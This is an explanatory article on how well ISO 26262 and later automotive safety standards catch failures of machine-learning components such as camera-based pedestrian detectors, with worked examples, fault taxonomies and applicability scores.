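# How well conventional software safety techniques catch machine-learning failures in cars

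## What conventional techniques were built to catch, and how ML components fail

Automotive software safety deals with the harm a car's software can do. Its methods, which predate machine learning, are coding rules, reviews, systematic hazard searches, tests with measurable coverage, deliberate fault injection, and backup systems. Engineers developed them for programs that people write line by line from a specification. Carmakers now also use machine-learning (ML) components, mainly to interpret camera images. Developers collect examples rather than write an ML component's rules, and a training algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the component's outputs match the examples closely enough. An ML component can fail to detect a person in the road even when its code contains no error, so it is unclear how much protection the older methods give.

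### Hazards, safety goals and the V model

The main standard is ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011 and revised in 2018. The 2018 edition addresses only hazards that arise from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It covers two kinds of failure: systematic failures, which come from a mistake in design or code and recur whenever the same conditions do, and random hardware failures, such as a memory cell that breaks.

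One example is a car with one forward-facing camera and automatic emergency braking. Its pedestrian detector, a neural network, receives each camera image and returns a box around every person in it, with a confidence score for each box. A hand-written program then drops the boxes with low scores, estimates how soon the car would reach the people in the remaining boxes, and commands full braking when that time falls below one second.

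Engineers distinguish between faults, failure modes and hazards. A fault is the underlying defect, such as a bug in the code or a wrong label in the training data. A failure mode is a way in which a component's output goes wrong, for example when the detector returns no box for a partly hidden pedestrian. A hazard is at the level of the whole vehicle, such as the car not braking for a person. A failure does not always become a hazard. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, a person steps out 25 metres ahead, and the brakes can slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. Stopping takes about 12 metres, so the car has 13 metres, or 0.9 seconds, in which to react. At 30 images a second, the car travels less than half a metre further if the detector misses the person in one image, but it will hit the person if the detector misses them in all 28 images taken during those 0.9 seconds.

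Work under ISO 26262 starts with the hazards, before anyone designs software. In a hazard analysis and risk assessment, engineers list what the vehicle could do wrong and in which situations. They rate each combination on severity of injury (S0 to S3), exposure, meaning how often the situation arises (E0 to E4), and controllability, meaning how hard it would be for a typical driver to avert the harm (C0 to C3). If no rating is zero, the sum of the three digits determines the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least demanding, to D. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. For a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian in town, analysts might choose S3, E4 and C2, because most drivers would brake for themselves, and this gives ASIL C. Without an attentive driver, the controllability rating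 becomes C3 and the level rises to D. The scales are qualitative, so two companies can rate the same hazard differently.

Engineers derive a safety goal from each hazard that matters. Here, the goal is that the car brakes for a person in its path. The goal inherits the hazard's ASIL, which passes down as they break the goal into requirements on functions, then on technical systems, and finally on hardware and software. A higher ASIL requires more rigour. For example, the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 makes no recommendation at ASIL A or B about running independent copies of a function in parallel, but recommends it at C and strongly recommends it at D. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examined how well that edition fits ML.

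Software development follows the V model. On the left arm of the V, engineers write safety requirements, design the architecture and then the individual units, and write the code, checking each step against the one before. On the right arm, they test the units, then the units joined together, then the complete software against the safety requirements. They also write a safety case, an argument that links each hazard to its safety goal, requirements and test results. This process depends on dividing the software into separate units. Some developers have trained a single network to turn raw images into steering commands. Salay and colleagues advised against encouraging this under ISO 26262, partly because such a system has no stable division into components that an assessor could examine one at a time.

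Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, summarise the conventional approach as the principle that if developers work with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failure falls to an acceptable level. They add that the principle does not centre on measuring error rates, so rigour is used as a substitute for measurement. This is reasonable only where such rigour does lower the failure rate, and for ML components that link needs its own evidence.

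The same work sorts the software methods by what they do about faults. Coding rules and good design practice prevent them. Verification and testing find them so that engineers can repair them. Fault tolerance stops the remaining faults from causing failures. A useful fourth category, which Salay and Czarnecki do not list separately, is showing that faults of a stated kind are absent. A mathematical proof can do this for a program, but a passed test cannot. In the braking program, a rule against using one variable name for two purposes prevents a mix-up between two distances. A unit test finds a mix-up that slipped through. A second, independent estimate of distance stops a remaining mix-up from causing a failure, and a proof can establish that no input makes the program divide by zero.

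### The assumption of a full specification

Verification checks a program against its requirements. The braking program must command full braking when the time to collision falls below one second, so a reviewer can check the code against that requirement, and a tester can work out the correct output for any input. Salay and Czarnecki, crediting earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, find that the entire left arm of the V assumes that a component's safety requirements are complete and that engineers can check each refinement against them.

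Nobody can write the equivalent sentence for the detector. "Identify pedestrians" can be traced up to the hazard, as Salay and colleagues observe, but it can't be traced down very far, because no one can specify which arrangements of pixels amount to a pedestrian. Both analyses cite psychological research suggesting that rules only partly capture human categories and that people also need examples. If so, better requirements engineering will narrow this gap in the specification but not close it. The gap is also why developers turned to ML for this job.

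In practice, developers use a training set in place of the missing specification. But a training set covers only the images in it, whereas a specification covers every input that falls under its terms, possibly infinitely many. Training can't replace verification either, because it fits the model to the same examples a verifier would want to check it against.

Developers can still write partial specifications, which state properties that every correct output must have without fully determining the output. For example, Salay and colleagues suggest specifying that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, so that the software can discard any taller detection. This removes some false alarms but does not help when the detector misses a person, which is the failure that leads to the hazard here. Developers can also specify what the data must contain, such as a certain number of images taken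 at night and a certain number showing children, and check the dataset against those requirements. However, the requirements may themselves leave out some kinds of people.

### One missed pedestrian, five causes

A person in a wheelchair crosses the road at dusk. The detector returns no bounding box, and the car does not brake. At least five different faults or changes could cause this.

An ML component may fail because of a code bug. For example, a detector's network might be trained on images that store the red channel first, while the routine that feeds it camera images puts blue first. The program doesn't crash, but the detector performs worse. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar bug from an interview with a developer, whose program ran even though its data had loaded with the dimensions in the wrong order.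 Conventional techniques have a fair chance of catching the channel-order bug because the routine violates the interface's written definition.

A hardware bit flip can have the same result. Suppose a weight of 0.5 is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number and a disturbance flips the highest bit of its exponent. The weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸ and can swamp the rest of the network's computation. The program and the trained model are both correct, but the copy in memory is not. Salay and colleagues think this sort of fault only appears to be specific to neural networks. Error-correcting memory protects a weight as well as it protects any other number.

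Mislabelled training images cause failures that are harder to notice. The annotators followed an instruction to mark people who were walking, and left wheelchair users unmarked. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the difference between the network's boxes and the annotators' boxes, so whenever the network proposed a box around a wheelchair user, training pushed the weights away from that answer. The training code ran exactly as its designers intended. Testing may not reveal the error either. If the same annotators marked the test images, a detector that ignores wheelchair users scores better than one that finds them.

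A training set can be labelled correctly and still contain no wheelchair users, because none happened to cross in front of the recording vehicles. The detector then has no examples of wheelchair users to learn from, though its output for one may still be correct. Whether this gap is a fault is debatable, since no code or label is wrong. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) says that a deep-learning fault exists when the component's behaviour is inadequate for its task and the root cause is a human error during development or training. That definition settles most such cases. Under it, the gap is a fault if somebody should have collected the missing images.

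Distribution shift can occur even when the original work contained no error. Suppose the developers recorded plenty of wheelchair users with one model of camera. Two years later the carmaker changes supplier, the new camera shows dusk with less contrast, and the training data no longer resemble what the detector receives. Snow could also create a mismatch, but the cause then depends largely on the operational design domain, the written list of roads, weather and other conditions the function is intended for. If the list included snow but the training data did not, the developers left a gap from the start. If the list excluded snow, somebody has used the function outside its limits.

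| Cause of the missed pedestrian | What is wrong | Is the source code correct? | What a checker could compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code bug | The order of colour channels | No | The interface definition |
| Hardware bit flip | One weight in memory | Yes | A stored copy of the weights |
| Mislabelled images | The annotations | Yes | A sound labelling instruction |
| Kind of pedestrian absent from the data | The range of the data | Yes | A list of required kinds, if one exists |
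| Distribution shift | The match between data and road | Yes | Incoming images, once the change has happened |

Only the bug makes the code incorrect. The bug and the bit flip are the two causes that fit easily under ISO 26262, the bug as a systematic failure and the bit flip as a random hardware failure. A missing kind of pedestrian is a functional insufficiency, a limit of specification or performance that can cause a hazard even though nothing has malfunctioned. A companion standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers such hazards. Distribution shift also leads to a functional insufficiency. Mislabelling doesn't fit neatly under either standard, because it is a human mistake in development, like a bug, but shows up as poor performance.

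### The kinds of fault developers report

The five causes are illustrations. For the faults developers actually run into, the usual reference is the taxonomy by Humbatova and colleagues, which Jahangirova and colleagues still used to classify faults in their later study. Its makers labelled 1,059 items by hand: 477 discussions on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, 271 issues and pull requests from the code-hosting site GitHub, and 311 code changes from the same site. All of them concerned TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, the most popular frameworks for building neural networks. The team then interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners and put the result to another 21 in a survey. They arrived at 92 types of fault in five classes:

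- **Model**: faults in the structure of the network, such as the wrong type of network or too many layers.
- **Tensors and inputs**: arrays of numbers with the wrong shape, type or format.
- **Training**: the largest class, which takes in the quality and preparation of the data, wrong labels, settings such as the learning rate, the loss function that scores the network's errors, and mistakes in testing the trained model.
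- **GPU usage**: mistakes in using graphics processors.
- **API**: wrong or missing calls to the framework.

The colour-channel bug falls under tensors and inputs. Wrong labels and missing kinds of pedestrian fall under training. No class clearly fits the bit flip, because the GPU class covers programmers' mistakes. No class covers changes in the world after training, either.

The faults found depended heavily on the source. Wrong tensor shape was the most common fault in the forum and the repositories, with 21 instances against 5 in the interviews. "Not enough training data" came up 14 times in the interviews and never in the other material, while wrong labels came up 12 times in the interviews and once elsewhere. People do not open a ticket or post a question to report poor data. A carmaker that searches its own bug tracker for ML faults should therefore expect to find mainly those that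 resemble ordinary programming errors, which conventional methods are best suited to catch.

The survey supports this. Of its respondents, 95% had encountered problems with training data. Among those who rated these problems, 61% called them critical and 78% said they took a great deal of effort to find and fix. For wrong tensor shapes, 71% reported low effort and nobody reported high effort. These percentages come from about twenty people, and the interviewees worked in fields as different as finance and medical imaging, so a carmaker cannot use the figures to estimate how often each fault occurs in a pedestrian detector. They do suggest that data faults are not rare. Whether ML components also have failure modes of their own is a separate dispute, and Salay and colleagues argued that they do not.

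### Four properties that make checking hard

Developers expect to fix a known bug in a conventional program, but they don't expect a detector's error rate to reach zero, and a detector that misses some pedestrians may be the best one available. They estimate the error rate from a test set. If a detector misses 200 of the 10,000 pedestrians in the set, its estimated miss rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7% to 2.3%. This estimate holds only for pedestrians like those in the set. If ten of the 10,000 use wheelchairs, missing all ten instead of finding them all changes the overall miss rate by only 0.1 percentage points, which is smaller than the margin of error. Dangerous cases tend to be rare, so a low overall miss rate is little evidence that the detector handles them well. Salay and colleagues thought it unlikely that more or better training data alone could make the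 error rate low enough for high ASILs, and they wanted fault tolerance as well.

The missing specification makes this worse, because testers have no independent source of correct answers. They rely on people to label each test image, and those labels can contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels.

The third difficulty is opacity. A reviewer can follow the braking program's reasoning by reading it, but the detector's reasoning is spread over its weights, and reading those doesn't show how it handles wheelchairs. Salay and Czarnecki point out that because everyone is an expert on what pedestrians look like, a reviewer could spot bad logic in a detector even without a specification if the logic were readable.

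Retraining can introduce instability by changing behavior that developers meant to keep. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) attributes the safety concerns about AI in driver assistance to opaque, stochastic algorithms. A trained detector ordinarily gives the same output for the same image, so chance enters mainly during training. Training can settle on different weights from the same data, and the resulting networks may behave alike despite large internal differences. When an engineer repairs the braking program, colleagues can read the ten changed lines and retest what depends on them. But retraining a detector with added wheelchair images may change any of its weights, and it may then miss children it used to find. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) conclude that even fine-tuning,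 a short round of further training for a specific task, makes earlier proofs and validations obsolete. They also did not expect formal safety proofs for complex AI systems at that stage.

### Applicability and effectiveness

Given all this, it is tempting to go through the conventional techniques and ask which of them still make sense. Salay and colleagues did so, and sorted each technique by whether engineers can use it on an ML component as it stands, after adaptation, or not at all. That is a question about applicability: can anyone carry out the technique on an ML component? Effectiveness is how much the technique reduces failures of a stated kind, compared with not using it. If *m₀* is the detector's miss rate without the technique and *m₁* the rate with it, both for the same kind of pedestrian in the same conditions, then

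effectiveness = 1 − *m₁*/*m₀*.

A value of 1 means the technique removed every such miss, and 0 means it changed nothing. For a testing technique, *m₁* is the rate after developers have fixed the faults the tests found, because testing alone does not lower the rate.

Boundary-value analysis can be applied to an ML component and still miss serious failures. Testers choose inputs at the edges of the permitted range, which they can do without seeing inside the component. For the braking program, they would try times to collision of 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01 seconds. This works because programmers often get comparisons wrong at the edge, and because one branch of the code handles everything between the edges, so a few tests cover many inputs. For the detector, testers can supply an entirely black image, an entirely white one, and one with the smallest pedestrian that the requirements mention. They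 can finish in an afternoon and record a pass. But the detector has no branch that treats all the images in between alike, and none of the three images tests whether it detects wheelchair users. If it missed every wheelchair user before the tests, it still does afterwards, so the technique's effectiveness for that failure is zero. Edges chosen with more thought, such as the dimmest light in which a person is still visible, might do better, but this would have to be measured.

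A technique can also be effective against one kind of failure and useless against another, so a single effectiveness figure for redundancy would be misleading. Suppose a car has two detectors and brakes if either returns a box. If each misses 2% of pedestrians and the misses are independent, both miss only 0.04%, an effectiveness of 98%. But if the developers trained both on the same images, none of which showed wheelchair users, both may miss the same wheelchair user, in which case the second detector adds nothing. Salay and colleagues therefore recommended redundant detectors with both different models and different training sets.

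Getting such figures requires realistic faults to try the techniques on, and good collections are scarce. Jahangirova and colleagues examined five published benchmarks of supposedly real deep-learning faults, which researchers use to evaluate tools for testing and repair. Of the 305 eligible faults, 47 (15.4%) had realistic training data and matched the original report in code, fix and data. One of the faults that fell short came from a developer's post asking why a model for predicting chemical toxicity never gave a negative number. The benchmark replaced the original training data with the list of target values printed in the post, reshaped into eight columns.

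## ISO 26262's software methods assessed for ML, and the standards that followed

Much of Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, consists of tables. Each table lists the methods for one development step and marks, for every ASIL, whether ISO highly recommends a method, recommends it or makes no recommendation. A group at the University of Waterloo in Canada reviewed these lists twice to judge which methods suit a trained model.

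### Sorting the techniques

In 2017 Salay and colleagues counted 75 techniques in the then-current 2011 edition of ISO 26262. Of these, 34 concern a single software unit, such as the pedestrian detector or the braking program, and 41 the architecture that connects the units. The team assumed that ML would appear only inside units and that people would still write the code connecting them.

Most of the unit-level techniques that needed no change treat the component as a black box, regardless of how it was built. Examples are boundary-value analysis and error guessing, in which testers try inputs that experience tells them are troublesome. Fault injection reaches inside the component but also needed no change, because an engineer can cut a link in a network or change a weight at random. A walk-through, in which a programmer leads colleagues through the code step by step, needs adapting because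 a network's weights contain no steps to follow. The rule against using one variable name for two purposes does not apply to a model that has no variable names.

About 40% of the 34 techniques (13 or 14) were unusable on an ML component. The share was nearly the same among only the techniques that ISO recommends. Many of the techniques that ISO highly recommends could be used unchanged, but mainly at the lower ASILs, so they help little with a pedestrian detector at ASIL C or D.

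Salay and colleagues traced the mismatch to a bias towards imperative languages such as C and Java, in which a program is a sequence of commands. The bias also causes problems for functional and logic programming, even when no learning is involved. Some of the 40% therefore reflects the programming style the tables assume, and rewording the tables could remove that part of the mismatch.

In August 2018, Salay and Czarnecki went through every software requirement in Part 6 and counted 83 methods. The eight extra methods are probably the eight coding guidelines on their list. They judged the 34 unit-level methods as follows.

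| Group of methods | Number | Can developers use them on an ML component? |
|---|---|---|
| Notations for describing a design | 4 | Yes. Developers already describe networks in words, diagrams and equations |
| Design principles for code, such as limited use of pointers | 10 | No |
| Verification | 8 | Generally, but walk-throughs and inspections need a readable model |
| Kinds of unit test | 5 | Four of them, some only in part. Comparing a design model with the code produced from it does not carry over |
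| Ways of deriving test cases | 4 | Yes, as far as a partial specification reaches |
| Measures of code coverage | 3 | Not directly, though similar measures exist for networks |

Both teams judged each method by reasoning about it, without trying it on a trained model. A "yes" in the table therefore means only that they considered the method applicable, since they did not test whether it was effective.

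### Scoring what remains

Salay and Czarnecki also put numbers on the two obstacles they considered most serious: the missing specification, and the fact that nobody can read the model's reasoning. For each obstacle they asked which methods would still be usable, and weighted each method by how strongly ISO recommends it. The score at a given ASIL *a* is

S(*a*) = Σ C(*m*) × R(*m*, *a*) ÷ Σ R(*m*, *a*),

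where both sums run over all methods *m* of one type. C(*m*) is 1 if the method remains usable and 0 if it does not. R(*m*, *a*) is 2 if ISO highly recommends the method at that ASIL, 1 if ISO recommends it, and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average over the four ASILs.

Three invented verification methods show how this works for a model that nobody can read:

| Invented method | C | R at ASIL A | R at B | R at C | R at D |
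|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues read through the logic | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A tool checks a stated property | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| An engineer traces the order of operations by hand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Score** | | 1/3 = 0.33 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/5 = 0.40 |

The average is 0.43. A plain count would give one in three, and the weighted score is higher because ISO favours the surviving method at most levels. Applied to the real methods, the formula gave these scores:

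| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but an unreadable model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

About half of all the methods cannot be used without a specification. If people cannot read the model, three quarters of the verification methods are unusable, but almost all the testing methods still work because a tester needs only inputs and outputs.

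A camera-based pedestrian detector usually has neither a full specification nor a readable model, and Salay and Czarnecki gave no score for that case. Their figures imply that the scores cannot exceed 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing, because a method that fails without a full specification also fails when the model is unreadable as well. The verification score may be much lower, depending on how many of the methods that work without a full specification also work with an unreadable model.

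The weights in these scores come from ISO's recommendations, not from any count of faults found, so a testing score of 0.97 does not mean that tests still find 97% of faults. The formula also treats each method as either usable or unusable, although several are only partly usable for ML. Requirements-based testing, for example, can check a detector only against whatever partial specification exists.

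### What two practitioners said

Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018), in *Automotive safety and machine learning*, asked two experts in automotive functional safety about 27 of the 34 methods on the Waterloo list, the ones that ISO 26262 highly recommends at ASIL D. The Waterloo group had judged that seven of the 27 needed adaptation. The experts answered in writing and then gave interviews of 48 and 30 minutes.

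Both proposed moving requirements from the finished network to the process that produces it. Inspections would then cover the training tools and the network's design instead of its weights. Both also called for better test design, with ways to detect when a model is uncertain or an input lies outside what it was trained on.

Their answers on branch coverage, the share of a program's branches that a set of tests runs, show the difference between applicability and effectiveness most clearly. According to the interview results, existing tools already support it, so it can be applied. But Henriksson and colleagues concluded that full branch coverage of a neural network is irrelevant, and that developers should care about sensitivity instead, because a slight change to the input should not make the output jump. On this view, a company could meet the coverage requirement with software it already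 owns without learning anything about the detector.

Only two people took part, and they were not an independent check because the researchers had sent them the Waterloo group's comments along with the list. The study is better evidence of how much these verdicts depend on judgement. Going by the 2017 assessment, Henriksson and colleagues recorded the comparison of design model and code as one of the seven methods that needed adapting. A year later, Salay and Czarnecki called the same method inapplicable. Henriksson and colleagues also thought that methods such as initialising variables make a unit easier to understand, and so remain relevant to ML. The Waterloo group agreed that this was their purpose but not that the methods themselves were still relevant.

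### What the Waterloo group wanted changed

To address the 40% of techniques that were unusable, the group proposed that ISO define each technique by its intent. For example, the rule about variable names is meant to prevent confusion that might hide a bug, so the standard could instead require "accepted clarity increasing" techniques and let developers choose one that suits a neural network. This would remove the bias towards C while preserving each technique's purpose.

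Someone must then supply the technique, and Salay and Czarnecki acknowledged that ML had no generally accepted design principles to replace ISO's ten. Stating the intent also changes what an assessor needs to know. A tool can check in a few minutes that nobody reused a variable name, but deciding whether a heat map over an image makes a detector clearer to its reviewers requires evidence about reviewers. The proposal therefore makes effectiveness harder to ignore but does not provide a way to measure it.

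They make a more concrete proposal for data, which is to check the dataset against written requirements. The dataset should cover the range of possible inputs, with more examples where an error would do more harm. If the requirements name three levels of light, four degrees of concealment and five kinds of pedestrian, there are 60 combinations, such as a half-hidden wheelchair user at dusk. A script can count the images in each combination and report the empty ones. But the counts do not show whether 50 images are enough or whether the labels are correct.

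Salay and Czarnecki also proposed that developers check at the start of a project whether they can completely specify a safety requirement. If they can, they should program it without ML. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" qualifies because lidar, radar and ordinary signal processing can handle it, but "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" doesn't. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so the obstacle requirement is stricter and can replace the pedestrian one for avoiding collisions, unless the car must choose which of two obstacles to hit.

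ISO 26262's existing wording is unexpectedly demanding for ML. Unit tests must demonstrate the specified functionality at every ASIL, which Salay and Czarnecki took to mean that developers must assess each test-set failure individually. If a detector misses 200 of 10,000 pedestrians, developers must investigate all 200 misses. The standard accepts a very low failure rate for hardware, because random hardware failures never disappear entirely, but makes no such allowance for software. Salay and Czarnecki kept this strict reading and added a requirement that developers find out why each test passed or failed, since a detector might find pedestrians in the test images only because they stand on zebra crossings.

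### End-to-end driving

The Waterloo group's last major proposal was to keep ML inside individual components and avoid end-to-end networks, such as the one Nvidia engineers trained in 2016 to steer directly from camera images. Salay and colleagues objected that these networks lack stable components, and cited research showing that end-to-end training can in some cases need exponentially more data than training a system with a programmed structure. They recommended that ISO 26262 allow ML only at the component level, which went further than advising ISO not to encourage the end-to-end approach.

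Industry adopted end-to-end networks without waiting for this. Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which reached customers widely in early 2024, uses a single end-to-end network for city streets that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code, according to its release notes. A driver must still supervise the system. By November 2024, Ullrich and colleagues were treating end-to-end architectures as an ordinary design option in automated driving and expected the overall complexity of these systems to keep rising.

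ISO has not adopted the restriction either. Its specification for AI in vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, applies to any AI method and any vehicle function. It includes an annex on identifying software units within systems based on neural networks, so the committee evidently still considered units worth looking for.

The Waterloo scores do not apply to an end-to-end system, because both assessments assumed a hand-written architecture around the ML component, where engineers can check one part's output before the next part uses it. In the example car, the braking program can discard a box that implies a person three metres tall. If one network turns images into brake commands, there may be no box to discard, and a conventional check can examine only the input images and the output command.

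### Hazards without a malfunction: ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, the largest omission in ISO 26262. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention. Salay and colleagues had made a similar recommendation, to widen the definition of a hazard to include harmful interactions between people and automation. But Salay and Czarnecki found in 2018 that the draft of ISO 21448 handled performance limits through hazard analysis and vehicle tests and set no requirements for how developers build the software.

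*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, published in February 2026 by a team at the chipmaker Qualcomm, works through the example of a feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. The hazard arises when the perception system mistakes a similar-looking road beside a motorway for the motorway itself and offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

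Under ISO 26262, the team rated this hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. The digits add up to 6, too low for any ASIL, so ordinary quality management is enough. The team judged that the driver remains responsible for using the feature in the right place. ISO 21448 does not use exposure in its screening, and it requires a further assessment of the remaining risk for any hazard with severity and controllability both above zero. This hazard therefore needed that assessment despite having no ASIL. The difference matters for ML because many perception components have no ASIL, and the team reports a persistent belief that such components are free of hazards.

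The rest of the example is hypothetical. The team assumed that the remaining risk was too high and wrote requirements to reduce it. The system must combine GPS, camera and radar. It must tell whether the car is on a permitted road with at least 99% accuracy and no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must compute a confidence score at least five times a second and, if the score falls below 0.80, alert the driver and begin slowing within 100 milliseconds.

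Nobody built or tested this system, and its two error limits are hard to reconcile. If the system classifies the road each time it computes a confidence score, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% allows 1,800 of them to be wrong, while the other limit allows one. The team offered the list as a proof of concept, and it shows how engineers can derive measurable requirements from a hazard. But the thresholds are useful only once someone measures a system against them, and consistent ones would be easier to defend to an assessor.

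### From lists of methods to arguments

UL 4600, which the American standards body UL first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires the developer to write a safety case, with claims, arguments and evidence, and someone independent to assess it, but it doesn't prescribe a fixed list of techniques or a particular technology. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during operation to check whether the claims in the safety case still hold. For example, a company that claims its detector rarely misses wheelchair users needs a way to find out if that stops being true on the road.

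ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) also relies on arguments. The committee concluded that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for it to set detailed process or product requirements that would reduce risk to an acceptable level. Each project must therefore make its own argument that its AI elements are safe. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI and extends ISO 21448 for its functional insufficiencies. It also covers systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance.

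ISO/PAS 8800 matches several of the Waterloo proposals. It sets out a full life cycle for datasets, including requirements, verification and maintenance. According to ISO's August 2024 draft, an annex tailors Part 6 of the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 for ML. This annex is the committee's counterpart to the Waterloo assessments, but it is informative, meaning that it gives guidance and sets no requirements. A month before ISO/PAS 8800 was published, Ullrich and colleagues found that car-specific AI standards covered data and the whole life of a system less well than general AI standards did. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on each.

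These standards are still changing. By June 2026 ISO had marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision. In February 2026 the Qualcomm team was still working from the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, while a third edition was in preparation. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) also publish ISO/IEC TR 5469, which gives general guidance on AI and safety functions in any industry. It includes a class of AI technology for which existing safety standards are enough, which for cars means ISO 26262 alone. The two bodies have been drafting ISO/IEC TS 22440 to turn such guidance into requirements. A carmaker that chooses its methods today may have to justify them again under different wording.

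### A battery estimator under ISO/PAS 8800

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a neural network and supports the work with an experiment. The network estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery from its voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and, in extreme cases, go into thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature.

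Skoglund and colleagues at RISE, a Swedish research institute, placed a conventional program beside the network to monitor it. The monitor reads voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate before it leads to thermal runaway. Engineers develop and test the monitor with conventional methods under ISO 26262, and use ISO/PAS 8800 for the network. ISO 21448 does not apply because the component has no complex sensors such as cameras. The team warns that the monitor must be able to intervene in every failure mode of the network, or safety will still depend partly on the network.

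The team corrupted the network's inputs to test how bad sensor data affects its estimates. A computer stores each reading as 64 bits, and the team held one bit at 0 or 1 through an entire discharge of the battery. They tested both values for 62 of the 64 bits in each of the three inputs, for a total of 372 faults. They then compared the network's estimates with those it gave for clean data.

Faults in the voltage changed the estimates most, followed by current and then temperature. An engineer could not have predicted this order from the inputs alone, because among the faults that held a bit at 0, those in the temperature data distorted the readings most but changed the estimates least. Some faults also had no noticeable effect for part of the discharge. For example, holding the eleventh bit of the voltage at 1 noticeably changed the estimates only once the charge had fallen below about 44%.

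The arithmetic of the stored numbers suggests that a conventional range check, one of the error-detection mechanisms in ISO 26262, could have caught some stuck-bit faults but not others. The network's inputs run from 0 to 1. If the voltage input is 0.4 and its eleventh bit sticks at 1, the stored value becomes 1.6, which the check rejects without any knowledge of the network. If the third bit sticks at 0 instead, the value becomes practically zero, which is within the range, so the check accepts it. Catching that fault requires a different check, such as one for a reading that never changes.

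The experiment is evidence of the network's sensitivity, not its safety. Skoglund and colleagues measured how far the network's estimates moved from its own earlier estimates, not how far they were from the true charge. They left evaluation of the monitor, which is supposed to prevent thermal runaway, to future work.

### Whether anyone must show that a measure works

For most development techniques, ISO 26262 requires only evidence that they were applied. A company that needs to inspect its code keeps records of the inspections but does not have to show how many faults they found. The standard is stricter about safety mechanisms, the parts of the vehicle that detect or control a fault during driving. Part 4 lists methods for testing how accurately and quickly such a mechanism responds and how many of the possible failures it covers. Drawing on these lists, Skoglund and colleagues said that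 an assessor should confirm that suitable measures exist and that test results show them to be effective. A range check in the battery estimator would need such test results, but a walk-through of its code would not.

The newer documents focus mainly on the outcome. Under ISO 21448, developers set a limit for the remaining risk and gather evidence that the function stays within it. The Qualcomm team's example limit is one undesired event per million kilometres. In its procedure, developers measure the system against each requirement, estimate the overall risk from the results, and tighten the requirements if the risk is too high. This improves on counting the methods applied, because a detector that misses wheelchair users can fail such a test even if its developers followed every table in Part 6, as long as the test includes enough wheelchair users.

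It still does not establish which measures helped. ISO/PAS 8800 covers categories of evidence, quantitative targets and evaluation of the whole argument, but neither published application took it to require a comparison of failures with and without a particular measure. Suppose a carmaker adds radar, a confidence threshold and a daily map update to the hands-off feature, and false activations fall below the limit, so the feature passes. The radar may account for the entire reduction. If the carmaker later drops the radar to save money, its safety case will still list two measures that were present when the system passed, though neither may have contributed.

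## Coding rules, static analysis and code coverage applied to driving software

Coding rules restrict what programmers may write. Static analysis tools search source code for known kinds of mistake without running it, and coverage tools record which parts of the code a set of tests has run. All three apply to code, so they are poorly suited to catching faults that come from a detector's training data. But every network in a car runs inside a large amount of ordinary code, and researchers who applied these techniques to it found many defects.

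### Apollo and the ISO 26262 guidelines

Much of this research uses Apollo, an open-source driving system that the Chinese company Baidu develops with more than 120 industrial partners. Alcon, Brando and colleagues describe its structure in *Main Sources of Variability and Non-Determinism in AD Software*. A perception module finds obstacles, lanes and traffic lights, and a prediction module estimates where other road users will go. A planning module chooses a path, and a control module turns it into steering and braking. Perception and prediction rely heavily on neural networks, while planning relies mainly on thresholds and hand-written rules. Like the example car, Apollo therefore has ML components inside a conventional program.

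*Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262* (Tabani et al., 2019) measured how well Apollo complied with many of ISO 26262's recommendations on software design, implementation and testing. A large part of driving software comes from the mainstream market and was not written with cars in mind, so there was reason to expect problems. *From Leaderboard to Deployment* (Camara, Adams and Givigi, 2026) summarises the result as significant gaps in compliance, particularly in modules that rely on deep-learning libraries for graphics processors (GPUs).

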